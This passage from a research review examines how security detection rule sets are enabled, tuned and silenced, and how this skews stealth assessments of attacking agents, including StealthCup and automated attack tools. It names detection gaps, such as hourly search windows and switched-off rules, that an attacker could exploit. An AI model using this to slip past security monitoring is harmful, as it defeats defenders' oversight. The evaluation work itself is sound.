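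Part of the difference may come from what the labels measure. Virkud and colleagues define severity as the potential damage from an attack, confidence as the likelihood that an alert indicates one, and risk as a combination of the two. Splunk's rules had no severity score, so the table uses risk for them. Splunk's high and critical rules covered 25% of techniques when filtered by risk and 46% when filtered by confidence. The vendors' own definitions also differ. Elastic says its severity ratings reflect its team's confidence that a match is suspicious or malicious, which is much closer to what Virkud and colleagues call confidence.

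Sigma lost less coverage than Splunk or Elastic, partly because nearly half of its rules were rated high. If SigmaHQ's default package of high and critical rules had been built from the October 2022 rules, it would have covered at most 62% of techniques, compared with 79% for the full repository. It might have covered fewer, because SigmaHQ also sorts rules into packages by status and type.

### Different labels for the same threat

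Virkud and colleagues also checked whether the vendors used the tags in the same way. They searched the three commercial rule sets for named threats, such as malware, hacking groups and known vulnerabilities, and found 191. Of these, 37 appeared in at least two rule sets, and only nine appeared in all three. For 19 of the 37, no two vendors shared a technique tag. The vendors agreed completely on the tags for only one threat. Of the 296 tags that any vendor had given to the 37 threats, they agreed on 37, or 12.5%.

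The small overlap in named threats is weak evidence that the products detect different things, because a general rule can catch a piece of malware without naming it. Two rules about the same hacking group may also have different tags because they look for different things the group does. But tags differed even when the rules were almost identical. Elastic and Splunk each had a rule to detect someone running `nslookup`, a standard tool for looking up internet addresses, with certain options. Splunk's rule included one option that Elastic's didn't. Elastic filed its rule under Command and Control, the tactic for communicating with compromised machines, and Splunk filed its rule under Exfiltration.

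If a report sorts alerts by tactic, the same lookup could count as detected communication on Elastic and as detected theft on Splunk. MITRE staff told Virkud and colleagues that this variety might not be a problem and could even be good. That seems right when an analyst uses a tag to interpret an alert, but much less so when someone compares tag totals.

### Newer counts

Elastic's and Splunk's rule sets have roughly doubled since 2022. Elastic's current documentation lists over 1,000 rules. For Splunk, *Rule-ATT&CK Mapper (RAM)* (2025) reported over 1,600 in December 2024. Splunk (2026) reported over 1,900 in February 2026, and its catalogue lists 1,943 for content version 5.17.0. The comparison is rough because Virkud and colleagues excluded untagged and unfinished rules from the 2022 counts.

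The number of Sigma rules depends on what one counts. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran report 3,110 rules in the main rule set on 10 April 2026. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, report 3,921 active rules on the same day. *Sigma-Hunter* (2026), published in October, describes a collection of 3,635. Of these, 3,072 are generic, 433 concern specific current threats and 130 are for threat hunting, in which analysts search for suspicious activity without waiting for an alert. SigmaHQ describes the hunting rules as broader in scope, so including them would probably raise the alert count out of proportion to their number.

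Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found Sigma rules for 329 techniques. This count can't be compared with the 151 from 2022, because 329 is more than all the techniques in version 11 and presumably includes sub-techniques. Their more useful finding is that half of the 329 techniques had three rules or fewer, and 84 had just one. If a team switches off a technique's only rule, or adds an exception that happens to fit the attacker's procedure, no other rule tagged with that technique will raise an alert.

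ATT&CK itself also changes. Version 19 renamed the tactic Defense Evasion as Stealth and moved part of it to a new tactic, Defense Impairment. SigmaHQ re-tagged its rules to match on 29 April 2026. A count by tactic would have changed that day even if every rule still matched exactly the same events. (The new name also invites confusion, since an action that ATT&CK files under Stealth may well raise an alert.)

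None of these newer works repeats the comparison between commercial products. The figure of about half is now four years old, and the rule sets behind it have changed a great deal.

### What is switched on by default

The makers of these rule sets have very different ideas of what should happen when a customer installs them.

| Rule set | What can raise alerts before anyone changes a setting | Severity labels | Default threshold |
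|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic prebuilt rules | A few rules, such as the one for alerts from Elastic's own EDR agent | Low, medium, high, critical | "Building block" rules stay out of the alert queue |
| Splunk security content | Nothing | Risk score from 0 to 100 | A total risk score, for detections that add up several events |
| Sigma | Nothing, because another system has to run the rules | Five levels, from informational to critical | High, in the default package |
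| Wazuh | Matches at level 3 or above | Numbered levels | Level 3 |
| Emerging Threats Open, in Suricata | Every rule that the provider has not disabled | Four, in the scoring by Kern and colleagues | The provider's choice of which rules to disable |

Elastic's "Install all" button adds every rule but doesn't turn the rules on, and Elastic's older documentation mentions only a few that turn on automatically. The company advises new customers to enable only rules for which they have data, leave out building block rules (which feed other rules) and start with critical and high severity. For most customers this leaves 30 to 80 rules, less than a tenth of the total.

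Splunk turns every detection off at installation so that customers can choose the relevant ones. According to Splunk's *Turn on the detection*, detections from its security content run every hour on the hour by default and search events that are between 10 and 70 minutes old. An event at 11:49 can raise an alert at 12:00, but one at 11:51 can't raise an alert until 13:00. On these settings, an agent that finished its attack in nine minutes would always finish before the first alert, however noisy the attack was.

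Emerging Threats Open is a free set of rules for network traffic, and Suricata's update tool downloads it if the user doesn't specify another source. Most of the rules the tool installs may be enabled by default. In an undated forum thread, *Suricata default rules (suricata.rules) not loading all rules*, a user reported 50,485 rules across three sources, of which 38,496 were enabled. A reply explained that providers ship some rules disabled, perhaps because the threat is out of date, or because the rule slows the system down or is experimental and likely to raise false alarms.

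Wazuh's level-3 minimum, by contrast, hides low-level matches without switching any rule off.

### What a coverage count can't show

A rule that catches one procedure is enough to mark a whole technique as covered. One Elastic rule that Virkud and colleagues reprint detects e-mail traffic on port 26, an unusual port that one malware family used, and is tagged Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol. The rule counts as covering that technique, although an attacker could send data out in many ways that don't involve e-mail or port 26. MITRE's guidance warns against assuming that detecting one method covers the whole technique.

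Very broad rules also count as coverage. A Splunk rule in the same study matches any use of `curl` or `wget`, two common programs for downloading files. Splunk gave it a confidence of 10 out of 100 and a risk score of 1, so few teams are likely to act on its alerts. It still counts as covering the technique of bringing tools into a network. Leaving out low-ranked rules removes rules like this one, but not narrow rules with high scores.

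Tags can also be wrong. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran point out that nobody checks Sigma's tags against what the rules match. In their example, a rule about failed attempts to reach the Windows service database is tagged as detecting attackers who list open windows.

A rule count also doesn't show whether a network records the events that each rule needs. Splunk's app uses a red X to mark detections whose data is missing, and in *enterprise security content update v5 0 0* Splunk asks customers not to enable them. On a cyber range with Windows logs but no cloud or e-mail logs, hundreds of enabled rules could have no chance of firing. If an assessor accurately reported that 1,900 rules were on, readers would greatly overestimate what the agent had avoided.

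Coverage also gives every technique equal weight, but an attack uses only some of them. A rule set that covers 50% of the catalogue might cover all ten techniques used in one attack and only two of the ten used in another. When interpreting a stealth result, it would be more useful to know which rules could have matched the agent's actions in the data the range recorded.

### Why "default rules" doesn't fully describe a test

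If a report describes an agent's attack on a network protected by "Elastic with default rules", the phrase could mean the few rules that turn on automatically, the 30 to 80 that Elastic suggests for beginners, or all of the more than 1,000 prebuilt rules with their original settings. An agent that looks stealthy against the first set could easily look clumsy against the third. With Splunk, "default rules" would literally mean no active detections, so any attack would go unnoticed.

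The report would also need to give the version of the rule set. Long and Evans examined 4,204 rule histories from Sigma and 2,655 from Splunk, and found that about 56% of the rules in each had their detection logic changed at least once. Of the rules that changed, half of Sigma's were first changed within about 60 days of publication, and half of Splunk's within about 148 days. Two assessors who download "the Sigma rules" six months apart will therefore run somewhat different tests.

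Published rules can include exceptions, called filters. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran found at least one filter in 653 of the 3,110 main Sigma rules, about one in five. These filters reflect false alarms that other organisations reported, perhaps from software that the test network has never run. The security team may add its own exceptions after installation.

The rules in commercial EDR products may not be available at all. Virkud and colleagues chose the products they studied partly because they could get the rules. Most leading vendors don't show theirs even to customers, who learn that a rule exists only when it fires. The rules are also only part of the configuration. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, count more than 100 baseline settings in Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint. If each could only be on or off, there would be about 10^30 possible combinations. Microsoft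 recommends that customers start each policy in a mode that only records what it would have blocked, watch the false alarms for 30 days and add exceptions for their own business software before enforcing it. Factory settings are easier for another assessor to reproduce, but customers who follow this advice soon change them.

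## How security teams select, tune and silence rules

Security teams keep changing their detection rules after installing them, mostly because of false alarms. Anyone who builds a cyber range that resembles a working network has to decide which of these changes to copy. Researchers have studied these changes by analysing alert records from companies that monitor clients' networks, and by interviewing the people who write rules and read alerts. Most of this work concerns rules for network traffic, so it is weaker evidence about EDR products.

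### What alert records show

Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022), in *Ruling the Rules*, analysed the records of a company that monitors hundreds of client networks using three commercial rule sets and one of its own. NCC Group named the company as Fox-IT in a blog post about the research, also titled *Ruling the rules* (2023). Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues (2025), in *Ruling the Unruly*, did similar work with another monitoring company, using data from two of its largest clients, a big educational institution and a medium-sized IT firm.

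| | Vermeer and colleagues | Teuwen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | About 130,000 | About 290,000, counting each version separately |
| Period of alert records | Nine years, to 2018 | 390 days, from June 2022 |
| Alerts | 62 million | About 30 million |
| Rules that raised any alert | About 20,000 | 791, leaving out rules marked as informational |
| Incidents | 150,000 | 42 |
| What counts as an incident | Alerts that analysts chose to investigate | At least one attack step appeared to succeed against a client |

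In the 2022 data, 672 rules, about 0.5% of the total, raised 80% of the alerts. Only 89 of those rules contributed to an incident, so the company could have silenced the other 583 without changing any investigation. Those 583 may still have been useful, because analysts never looked closely at their alerts and could have missed an attack behind one of them.

Analysts investigated 1.2% of all alerts, and about 0.3% involved a significant risk to the client. The 106 successful break-ins on record accounted for 734 alerts, or roughly one alert in 85,000.

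Some rules that look easy to drop proved useful. Teuwen and colleagues found that ten of their 42 incidents triggered only rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. One rule, written for the Zeus botnet and last updated in 2014, caught a different infection that behaved similarly. Another four incidents triggered only rules that were a week old or less, so an assessor who had frozen the rule set a month before those attacks would have had no rule for any of them.

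### Why teams tune against false alarms

Vermeer, Kadenko and colleagues (*Alert Alchemy*, 2023) asked 17 people who write or manage network rules at nine organisations what makes a rule good or bad. All 17 mentioned the number of alerts it raises and 16 mentioned false alarms, but only three named missed attacks as a main concern.

A security team notices a flood of false alarms the same day but may never learn about an attack it missed. The interviewers found barely any process for using missed attacks to improve the rules. One company tests new rules on the traffic of its biggest clients and takes a lack of alerts as a sign that a rule is well written, but a rule with a mistake that stops it from ever matching would also produce no alerts.

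Tuning usually starts before monitoring does. Eight of the nine organisations described an introductory period, typically several weeks, in which they learn what runs on a client's network and adjust the rules. They also adjust the rules to their own staffing. One analyst said the team could handle about 300 alerts a day, almost exactly the number it received. A larger team might keep rules that this one would have to switch off, even on the same network with the same attackers.

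Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven security operations centres (SOCs), the teams that monitor networks and handle alerts. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently raise false alarms, and five agreed that their tools frequently miss attacks. Some respondents worked at large companies that received over 100,000 alerts a day and had fewer than 20 analysts. At that volume, even 20 analysts working eight-hour shifts would have less than six seconds per alert.

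The title comes from an interviewee's estimate of the share of alerts that were false, not a measurement. The interviews also showed that "false" covers two problems. Sometimes a rule is badly written and matches things it shouldn't. More often, according to Alahmadi and colleagues, the rule matches what its author intended, but the activity has a legitimate reason. They call these alerts benign triggers. For example, a rule that correctly detects outdated versions of Java will still flood the team with alerts if a client has decided to keep hundreds of old installations. On a network without old Java, the same rule would produce no alerts and nobody would think of tuning it.

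Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) had reached a different conclusion in *Matched and Mismatched SOCs*. The 18 analysts and managers they interviewed did not regard false alarms as a major problem. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because teams that have already silenced their noisiest rules have fewer false alarms to complain about, and some analysts don't count benign triggers as false.

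### What each tuning decision hides

The bluntest way to deal with a noisy rule is to disable it. With commercial rules, this may be the only practical option, because the vendor's next update overwrites any edits. Interviewees in *Alert Alchemy* recalled a vendor rule that treated all use of SMB1, an outdated Windows file-sharing protocol, as malicious. Many client companies still used SMB1, and the rule produced so many alerts that it disrupted the whole monitoring operation. Once a rule is disabled, the team misses anything that only that rule would have caught. The noisiest rules tend to target activity that resembles everyday business on the network, so this is the activity that teams are most likely to miss when they disable rules.

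Sometimes a team can't accept that loss. Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed an analyst whose client sold drop-leaf tables. Every sale set off a rule for database attacks, because "drop table" is also a database command. The team kept the rule on, since it still needed to detect real attacks.

Vermeer and colleagues read a random sample of 50 updates to the company's own rules. Of these, 36% narrowed a rule so that it matched fewer events, and 10% made a rule more general. False alarms appear to drive much of this narrowing. Rules involved in at least one false-alarm incident received an average of 1.38 changes to their detection logic, compared with 0.45 for rules that had appeared only in genuine incidents.

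Narrowing a rule makes variants of a known attack harder to detect, because the rule fits one version more tightly. It may also hide failed attempts. Teuwen and colleagues discuss a rule that fires whenever somebody requests the administrator page of ColdFusion, a web server product. Most of its false alarms came from machines that didn't run ColdFusion. The researchers suggest raising an alert only if the server's reply shows that it granted access. An analyst would probably welcome that change, but it would alter the results for an assessor testing whether an agent's failed attempts are noticeable.

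Teams that block traffic automatically have a stronger reason to narrow their rules, because a false alarm can interrupt a client's business. The rules stay narrow if an assessor later runs them in detection-only mode.

An exception hides only activity that involves the exempted program, account or address. Teuwen and colleagues also examined a rule that detects the default label that programs written in the Go language attach to their web requests. Some malware uses that label, but so does plenty of ordinary software, and a single harmless program can set off the rule with every request it makes. An exception for that program would stop those false alarms. But some false alarms continue because, according to *Alert Alchemy*, writing exceptions for every unusual case would be too much work.

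Lowering a rule's severity keeps its matches on record but takes them out of the analysts' queue. The company that Teuwen and colleagues studied marked about 9,000 of its rules as informational. Analysts don't open an investigation because of these alerts, but use them as supporting evidence once something else has prompted one. This makes an attacker's early exploration of a network harder to notice, since much of it looks unremarkable on its own. If the attacker later does something more conspicuous, the team can go back and find the earlier steps.

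Merging repeats limits how often a rule can raise an alert. The Zeus rule waits for several suspicious lookups and then raises at most one alert every two minutes. The team still learns that something is wrong, but it can miss how much activity there is, and further activity from the same machine may be merged into an alert that somebody has already dismissed. Teuwen and colleagues found that rules without such limits caused significantly more unnecessary work.

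The last option is to require several weak signals before raising an alert, usually through a SIEM rule that combines events from different sources. The analysts whom Alahmadi and colleagues interviewed trusted these rules more than the alerts of any single tool, partly because they had written the rules for the network they were monitoring. But these rules make it harder to detect attacks that leave only one of the expected signals, or whose signals are too far apart in time for the rule to connect. Tuning elsewhere can also break them. For example, a rule that needs an alert from the network IDS can never fire if somebody has disabled the IDS rule that produces that alert.

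Few of these decisions are easy to reconstruct afterwards. Vermeer and colleagues had the company's rule histories, alerts and incident labels, but their data did not show which commercial rules analysts had suppressed by hand. An outside assessor trying to copy a typical company's settings will usually have much less information.

### Whether tuned rules are weaker

Each of these changes removes alerts, which helps the attacker if the rules are considered alone. But a team can respond only to alerts that somebody reads, so removing some can also help the defenders.

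Tuning can make a team more likely to notice an attack even when it removes some of the alerts the attack triggers. In an invented example, a team can read 300 alerts a day, but its untuned rules raise 3,000, ten of which come from an attack. If analysts pick alerts at random, they will read one of the ten on average and have about a 35% chance of reading none. If tuning cuts the total to 300 and removes six of the ten attack alerts, the analysts will read all four that remain. A researcher who counted only the attack alerts raised would conclude that detection had fallen by 60%.

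The example assumes that analysts choose which alerts to read at random. If severity levels reliably put the attack's alerts near the top of the list, the team would find them without any tuning. If the team had enough people to read all 3,000 alerts, tuning would save labour but lose six alerts.

Some evidence suggests that attention to alerts matters in practice. In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the US retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a newly installed detection product raised an alert about the malware, and that staff in Bangalore passed it to the SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. A plausible explanation is that earlier false alarms had made the SOC distrust alerts, but nobody can say whether better tuning would have changed the outcome.

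*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) reports a study in which twelve employees of a working SOC judged real alerts from their own organisation. 83% of their decisions were correct, although they could rarely give a correct justification. Showing an alert to an analyst therefore seems very useful. However, the participants knew they were being studied and may have looked more carefully than someone with hundreds of alerts still to clear.

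Rules written for particular clients also seem to do better than general ones. In the 2022 data, the company's own rules made up about 3% of the total but appeared in 27% of genuine incidents. On average, 74% of the incidents an in-house rule contributed to were genuine, compared with 68% and 65% for the commercial suppliers' rules. The gap is modest, and "genuine" is defined broadly enough to include incidents that analysts labelled "not interesting". The company also wrote its own rules for serious threats that the commercial sets neglected, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning. Still, it shows that adapting rules to a network can mean adding detection as well as removing it.

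Teuwen and colleagues go further and report that a SOC can apply their design principles to reduce workload while maintaining coverage. That is plausible for merging repeated alerts but harder to establish for changes that make a rule miss some activity. Their data contain only 42 known incidents, and they assume the company missed none, based on the company's own account and its dealings with clients. A change that hid a rare kind of attack could easily leave all 42 detections intact. None of these studies counted missed attacks before and after tuning, which would be needed to settle the question.

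### Tuned and untuned ranges

An untuned range raises alerts that many real teams have silenced, which makes an agent look noisier than it would be on a working network. But the range also lacks the rules a team would have written for that particular network, which makes the agent look quieter. An assessor has no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and can't tell from the range alone which is larger.

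A range can't be usefully tuned if nobody uses its network, because no rule raises false alarms. An assessor could spend several weeks on the introductory period that monitoring companies describe and finish with the same rules. If the only activity is the agent's, then the agent set off any rule that seems too noisy, and silencing that rule tunes the defence to miss the attack under test.

Borrowing a real organisation's settings doesn't solve this. Exceptions that name its computers and accounts will match nothing on the range. An exception for a common administration tool will still match. On the real network it removed thousands of harmless alerts, but on the range the agent may be the tool's only user, in which case the exception would suppress only alerts about the agent.

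Simulated users help if they are varied enough. If they repeat only a few office tasks, the assessor will soon remove the few false alarms they cause, and almost anything else will stand out. Real networks are less predictable. One team in the interviews by Alahmadi and colleagues spent time investigating a surge of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool, which coworkers had installed without telling them. Another learned to allow for a client whose offices were closed on Fridays.

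The benign baseline also has to be long enough to include rare bursts of alerts. Vermeer and colleagues examined 50 of the 672 busiest rules and found that 28% were normally quiet until a single event triggered them, sometimes thousands of times in a day. A week of recorded activity would probably miss most of those events. The assessor would then leave the rules on, whereas a team that had seen the bursts might have suppressed them years ago.

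Language models can speed up rule writing, but they don't remove the need for local knowledge. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to assess network rules written by language models. The larger models consistently wrote rules with valid syntax, but the experts considered the rules only partly fit for deployment because they weren't specific enough and 12% of cases contained faulty logic. In a preliminary survey of three practitioners, two named the network's layout as essential information for writing a rule.

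An assessor with a perfect simulation would still have to choose which team to imitate. Two of the organisations in *Alert Alchemy* write a separate set of fewer than 100 rules for each client, while others run tens of thousands of rules across all their clients. Some teams accept many false alarms for a severe new threat, and one interviewee would tolerate a false alarm rate of 50%.

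## Range experiments with human and scripted attackers

When several detection systems monitor the same attack on a cyber range, differences between their alerts can't come from the attacker. Researchers can also test several attackers against a single rule set. StealthCup, a hacking competition, used the first design with human teams, and the Swedish Defence Research Agency used the second with automated tools. Neither experiment separates the effects of the attacker from those of the detection content as cleanly as its design suggests.

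### How StealthCup worked

The Austrian Institute of Technology (AIT) runs StealthCup as a research project. The first event took place on 28 March 2025, in Vienna and online, according to CTFtime, a listing of hacking contests. That January, Kern, Skopik and colleagues (2025) had proposed testing IDSs through such contests because automated tests lack creativity, in *Towards Improving Intrusion Detection Systems Using Capture the Flag Events*.

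Kern and colleagues report that 52 people took part in 12 teams, nine from companies and three from academic research. Each team attacked its own copy of the same network, which combined an ordinary office network of centrally managed Windows computers with an industrial network in which an emulated controller ran a simulated water pump. The office goal was to create an administrator account with control over the office network, and the industrial goal was to push the controller into an unsafe state that would cause a chemical spill. All products ran in detection-only mode.

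Every team started from an attack machine inside the office network and could run much of the office attack from it. The EDR and other host software did not fully monitor that machine, so they could detect only the attack's effects on other computers, such as unusual logins. Some of the attackers' success at avoiding detection therefore probably came from sensor placement rather than the detection rules.

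The organisers used two open-source products, Wazuh to monitor the computers and Suricata to monitor the network, and two commercial ones, an EDR product and a network IDS. The paper calls the commercial products Vendor A and Vendor B because their licences forbid naming them. Several other vendors turned the organisers down, including Darktrace and ExtraHop, which said their products need about 500 machines to learn what normal activity looks like, far more than the range had. The results therefore provide little evidence about products that look for unusual behaviour instead of matching rules.

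Each alert added to a team's penalty according to the severity weights described earlier, and the team with the lowest penalty won. A dashboard showed teams their alerts in near-real time. A team that had triggered too many alerts could reset its network and its score. The first reset carried no extra penalty, but later ones multiplied the penalty, and each reset locked the team out for 15 minutes. Resets changed the usernames and passwords but not the network's weaknesses. After reaching a goal, a team could freeze its penalty by submitting a write-up of how it had avoided detection.

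### What the seven configurations caught

Eight teams reached the office goal, but only one completed the industrial goal without help from the organisers. That team won the competition overall, although it came last for stealth in the office contest because it had focused on finishing the whole attack.

Kern and colleagues matched the steps in the write-ups to 32 ATT&CK techniques. Eleven of these raised no alert in any of the seven configurations.

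The number of those 21 techniques that one configuration caught and another missed would directly measure the effect of detection content. Kern and colleagues chart detections for three of the teams but don't give this number. They write that the commercial products detected fewer attacks than the open-source ones, so at least one technique must have raised an alert on an open-source system and none on a commercial one. Researchers could probably work out the full count from the alerts and write-ups that the organisers released.

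Even that count would need careful interpretation, because a difference between Wazuh and Suricata could come from their rules or from the fact that Wazuh reads computer logs while Suricata reads network traffic. The cleanest comparisons are between rule sets within one product, because the sensor stays the same. Wazuh and Suricata each ran with a general rule set and with custom rules that the organisers had written for this network.

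Before the competition, the organisers ran each attack they had planned for and confirmed that Wazuh and Suricata, tuned with custom rules, detected all of them. During the competition, one credential-theft technique that should have raised an alert didn't, and Kern and colleagues assume that the teams found a way around the rule. An assessor who writes both the attacks and the rules can reach 100% detection fairly easily, but that figure is weak evidence of how well the rules will detect anyone else's attacks.

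Small differences in execution also affected detection. Two teams ran the same built-in Windows command on the same kind of server through different remote-control tools, and the EDR product raised an alert for only one of the two runs. Both runs would fall under the same ATT&CK technique, so an assessor's conclusion about whether the product detects that technique would depend on which team they watched.

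### The false-alarm figures

According to the paper's summary, the open-source systems had false-positive rates above 90%, and the commercial tools raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. For three teams, Kern and colleagues give the share of alerts that they judged likely or certainly harmless.

| Configuration | Team 2 | Team 6 | Team 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wazuh, default rules | 95% | 95% | 68% |
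| Wazuh, custom rules | 93% | 93% | 68% |
| Suricata, public rules | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| Suricata, custom rules | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Vendor A EDR, default | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vendor A EDR with an extra component, default | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Vendor B network IDS, default | 27% | 33% | 22% |

The summary is wrong about Suricata, whose share of false alarms never exceeded 14% and was lower than that of the commercial network IDS in every run. Only Wazuh went above 90%, and only for two of the three teams. The table therefore doesn't support a general contrast between open-source and commercial products.

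Wazuh's figure comes largely from counting low-severity alerts, which it raises by default for harmless events such as successful logins. Raising the alert threshold to medium would remove those alerts and might make Wazuh look much like the others. The organisers' custom rules barely changed the figure, presumably because they covered attacks and left the login alerts in place. Security teams usually tune differently, putting much of their effort into removing alerts.

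The share of alerts that are false also depends on the attacker, and a quieter attacker can make the same rule set look worse. Suppose harmless logins raise 95 alerts in every run. If the attack raises five more, 95% of the alerts are false. If it raises 45, the share falls to 68%, although the rules and the harmless activity are the same.

The zeros for the EDR product need similar caution. The StealthCup network had no real users or simulated user activity, so the product had few chances to raise a false alarm. The commercial products also raised few alerts in total. Vendor B's 22% is consistent with two false alarms out of nine alerts, and one alert more or less would change such a figure by several points.

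### What the scoreboard did to the attack

StealthCup's attackers could see which of their actions raised alerts and try something else. Kern and colleagues report that the teams' scores improved steeply over the day. The researchers had also planted decoy files that raised an alert when opened. Teams triggered these in early runs but seem to have avoided them in later ones.

The 11 silent techniques are therefore partly a product of rehearsal. The teams had to submit write-ups only for their final, validated runs, so the analysis mostly covers attacks that people had already adapted to these particular rules. An intruder without a view of the defender's alerts might well do worse. (Real intruders can test their tools against a commercial product at home, but they can't usually do this with a rule that a company wrote for its own network.)

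The weights gave teams much more reason to avoid Suricata's alerts than Wazuh's. For low-severity alerts, 200 from Wazuh carried the same penalty as one from Suricata, and for critical alerts the ratio was ten to one. If teams did avoid Suricata's alerts more, Suricata would have recorded fewer detections than under equal weights. The weights made sense for scoring a contest, but they make it harder to use the same data to rank the products.

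Kern and colleagues put more trust in the realism of the attacks. They compared the attacks with a US government advisory on Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has broken into American infrastructure. The teams used all 28 of the advisory's techniques that were possible on the range. This supports the claim that the range exercised realistic kinds of activity, but it is weaker evidence that the attacks would be as hard to notice as Volt Typhoon's, because the teams had a dashboard and a reset button that real attackers lack.

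### Four automated tools against one rule set

*An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, by Holm and Helgeson, compared four programs that attack a network without a human operator. Caldera comes from MITRE, and Lore is the Swedish agency's own tool. Deep Exploit scans servers and tries known exploits against them, and Infection Monkey tries to spread from one machine to the next. None of the four relied on a language model.

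The range had 56 machines, and programs on some of the workstations imitated users who opened files and browsed the web. Each tool started from one of four positions: a Windows account with administrator rights over all the workstations, an ordinary Windows account, a Linux account with full control of its machine, or an ordinary Linux account. It ran for six hours, and then the researchers restored every machine for the next test. They completed 283 tests, or 1,698 hours of attacks, in November and December 2024.

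Wazuh monitored the range throughout, using data from agents on most of the machines and from Snort, a network IDS. The researchers imported SigmaHQ's public rules and modified them to suit the range. They counted only alerts with a priority of 6 or higher, a much stricter threshold than Wazuh's default of 3. The paper doesn't break the alerts down by rule, so readers can't tell whether a few noisy rules produced most of them.

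| Tool | Machines found (of 56) | Machines taken over (of 55) | Average alerts per test | Standard deviation of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caldera | 15 | 4 | 8,604 | 4,609 |
| Deep Exploit | 0 | 0 | 9,718 | 371 |
| Infection Monkey | 13 | 0 | 8,736 | 484 |
| Lore | 56 | 53 | 9,983 | 950 |

Failed attacks can raise almost as many alerts as successful ones. Lore took over nearly the whole network but raised only 3% more alerts than Deep Exploit, which took over nothing. Deep Exploit made about 2,000 failed attempts to exploit servers and sent about 4,000 probes to web applications.

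Holm and Helgeson list alerts and achievements in the same table but don't combine them. Dividing alerts by captured machines gives about 190 for Lore and roughly 2,200 for Caldera. The other two tools have no ratio because they captured no machines. By this measure Lore was by far the most discreet, although it triggered the most alerts.

The ratio is also flawed because it includes alerts raised after an attacker with a goal could have stopped. Lore had taken over nearly everything after about three hours, but the researchers counted alerts for all six. StealthCup handled this better by letting teams freeze their penalty once they reached a goal.

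A more serious gap is that the paper gives no benign baseline, meaning an alert count for six hours in which no tool ran. Some unknown part of each total may therefore come from the simulated users and the range itself. Infection Monkey's alert totals hardly varied, even though it carried out about 550 actions when it started on Windows and about 130,000 when it started on Linux. Most of the extra actions were attempts to contact addresses on an internal network segment of the starting machine, and the sensors may not have seen them. But the steady totals could also mean that many of the alerts had little to do with the tool.

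The raw totals show 14% more alerts for Lore than for Infection Monkey. If background activity caused 4,000 of the alerts in every test, a number invented for illustration, Lore would still have caused more alerts than Infection Monkey, but the difference would be 26%.

### Why Caldera's alerts varied so much

Caldera had the lowest average number of alerts of the four tools, but its standard deviation shows that the average alone is a misleading measure of how quiet it was. Caldera raised significantly more alerts than the others when it started as a Windows administrator, and significantly fewer when it started on Linux.

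The extra alerts were associated with administrator rights on Windows. The paper's summary attributes them to "elevated privileges", which is too broad. Full control of a Linux machine is also an elevated privilege, and Caldera raised fewer alerts with it.

Holm and Helgeson explain that when Caldera had those rights, it mainly carried out actions that Wazuh could log. It performed about 9,000 actions from that starting point. On Linux it performed about 25,000 but triggered fewer alerts. The Linux count was higher because Caldera started some 200 copies of its agent on the first machine and ran the same commands through each. A Sigma rule that applies only to Windows, like the one for `whoami`, won't match the same command on Linux, however often an attacker runs it.

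Caldera may also have raised more alerts when it started as a Windows administrator because it reached more computers. It took over other machines only in those tests. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, because the starting account changed both what Caldera did and how far it got. Running the recorded events through a rule set with better Linux coverage would help, provided that the sensors recorded the Linux activity.

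In either case, Caldera used the same planning method and library of actions on Linux as on Windows, so it hadn't become stealthier. The monitoring on Linux raised fewer alerts about what it did. An assessor who ran only the Linux tests would have called the tool quiet, although it was the noisiest of the four in the Windows administrator tests.

Holm and Helgeson cite other measurements of Caldera. A 2022 thesis by Elgh counted event logs on a Windows system and ranked Caldera second noisiest of four tools. In a 2024 experiment by Orbinato and colleagues, five antivirus products each detected most of Caldera's actions. The settings and comparison tools differed each time, so these results don't contradict one another, but nobody could combine them into a single stealth score for Caldera.

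### A product set up to suit an exercise

Organisers sometimes weaken detection on purpose. In Defence Cyber Marvel, a UK Ministry of Defence exercise, some teams defend networks and others attack them. The 2026 edition ran from 9 to 13 February and involved more than 2,500 people. Elastic supplied the defenders' monitoring, and Garside's *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* describes how the company configured it.

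Elastic first switched its EDR product to detection-only mode, then turned off the product's memory-threat feature completely, including its alerts. Garside explains that this feature finds most of the programs that attacking teams plant on computers, which would "rather spoil the game". Towards the end of the exercise, once the attackers had a strong foothold, Elastic let the defenders use the product's full capability.

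These choices make sense for training, since defenders learn little from an attack that ends in the first hour. But a report that described the product as "EDR in detection-only mode" would be accurate but omit the change that mattered most to the attackers, which was turning off the memory feature. That change removes alerts as well as blocking, and if Garside is right about how much the feature finds, the lost alerts are the ones most likely to expose the attackers' tools. The size of the effect is uncertain because he gives no figures and works for the company that sells the product.

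The settings also changed during the week, so an attacker's program that raised no alert on Monday could have raised one on Friday, even if the program stayed the same. Elastic installed its full set of prebuilt SIEM rules for each team, but installing rules doesn't enable them, and Garside doesn't say how many were enabled.

### Why a score may not transfer to another rule set

StealthCup's organisers released their recordings, so other researchers can test new rules on the recorded attacks. These tests could easily overstate how good the new rules are, because the StealthCup teams spent a day learning to avoid the alerts on their dashboard but had no chance to adapt to the new rules. If the new rules catch 25 of the 32 techniques and the original configurations caught 21, the new rules may be better, or they may be unfamiliar to the attackers. Researchers would need new runs in which teams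 could see the new rules' alerts to find out which explanation is right.

The automated tools partly avoid this problem, because they worked from rules and trained models that nobody had built around the Wazuh alerts on this range. Their recorded attacks should give a fairer comparison between rule sets. But a fixed tool can't show how long a rule keeps working once attackers have noticed it. Holm and Helgeson also acknowledge that the range resembled ones Lore had encountered before, which favours Lore. They switched off the filters Lore normally uses to avoid unwanted actions, so its alert total might differ under its usual settings.

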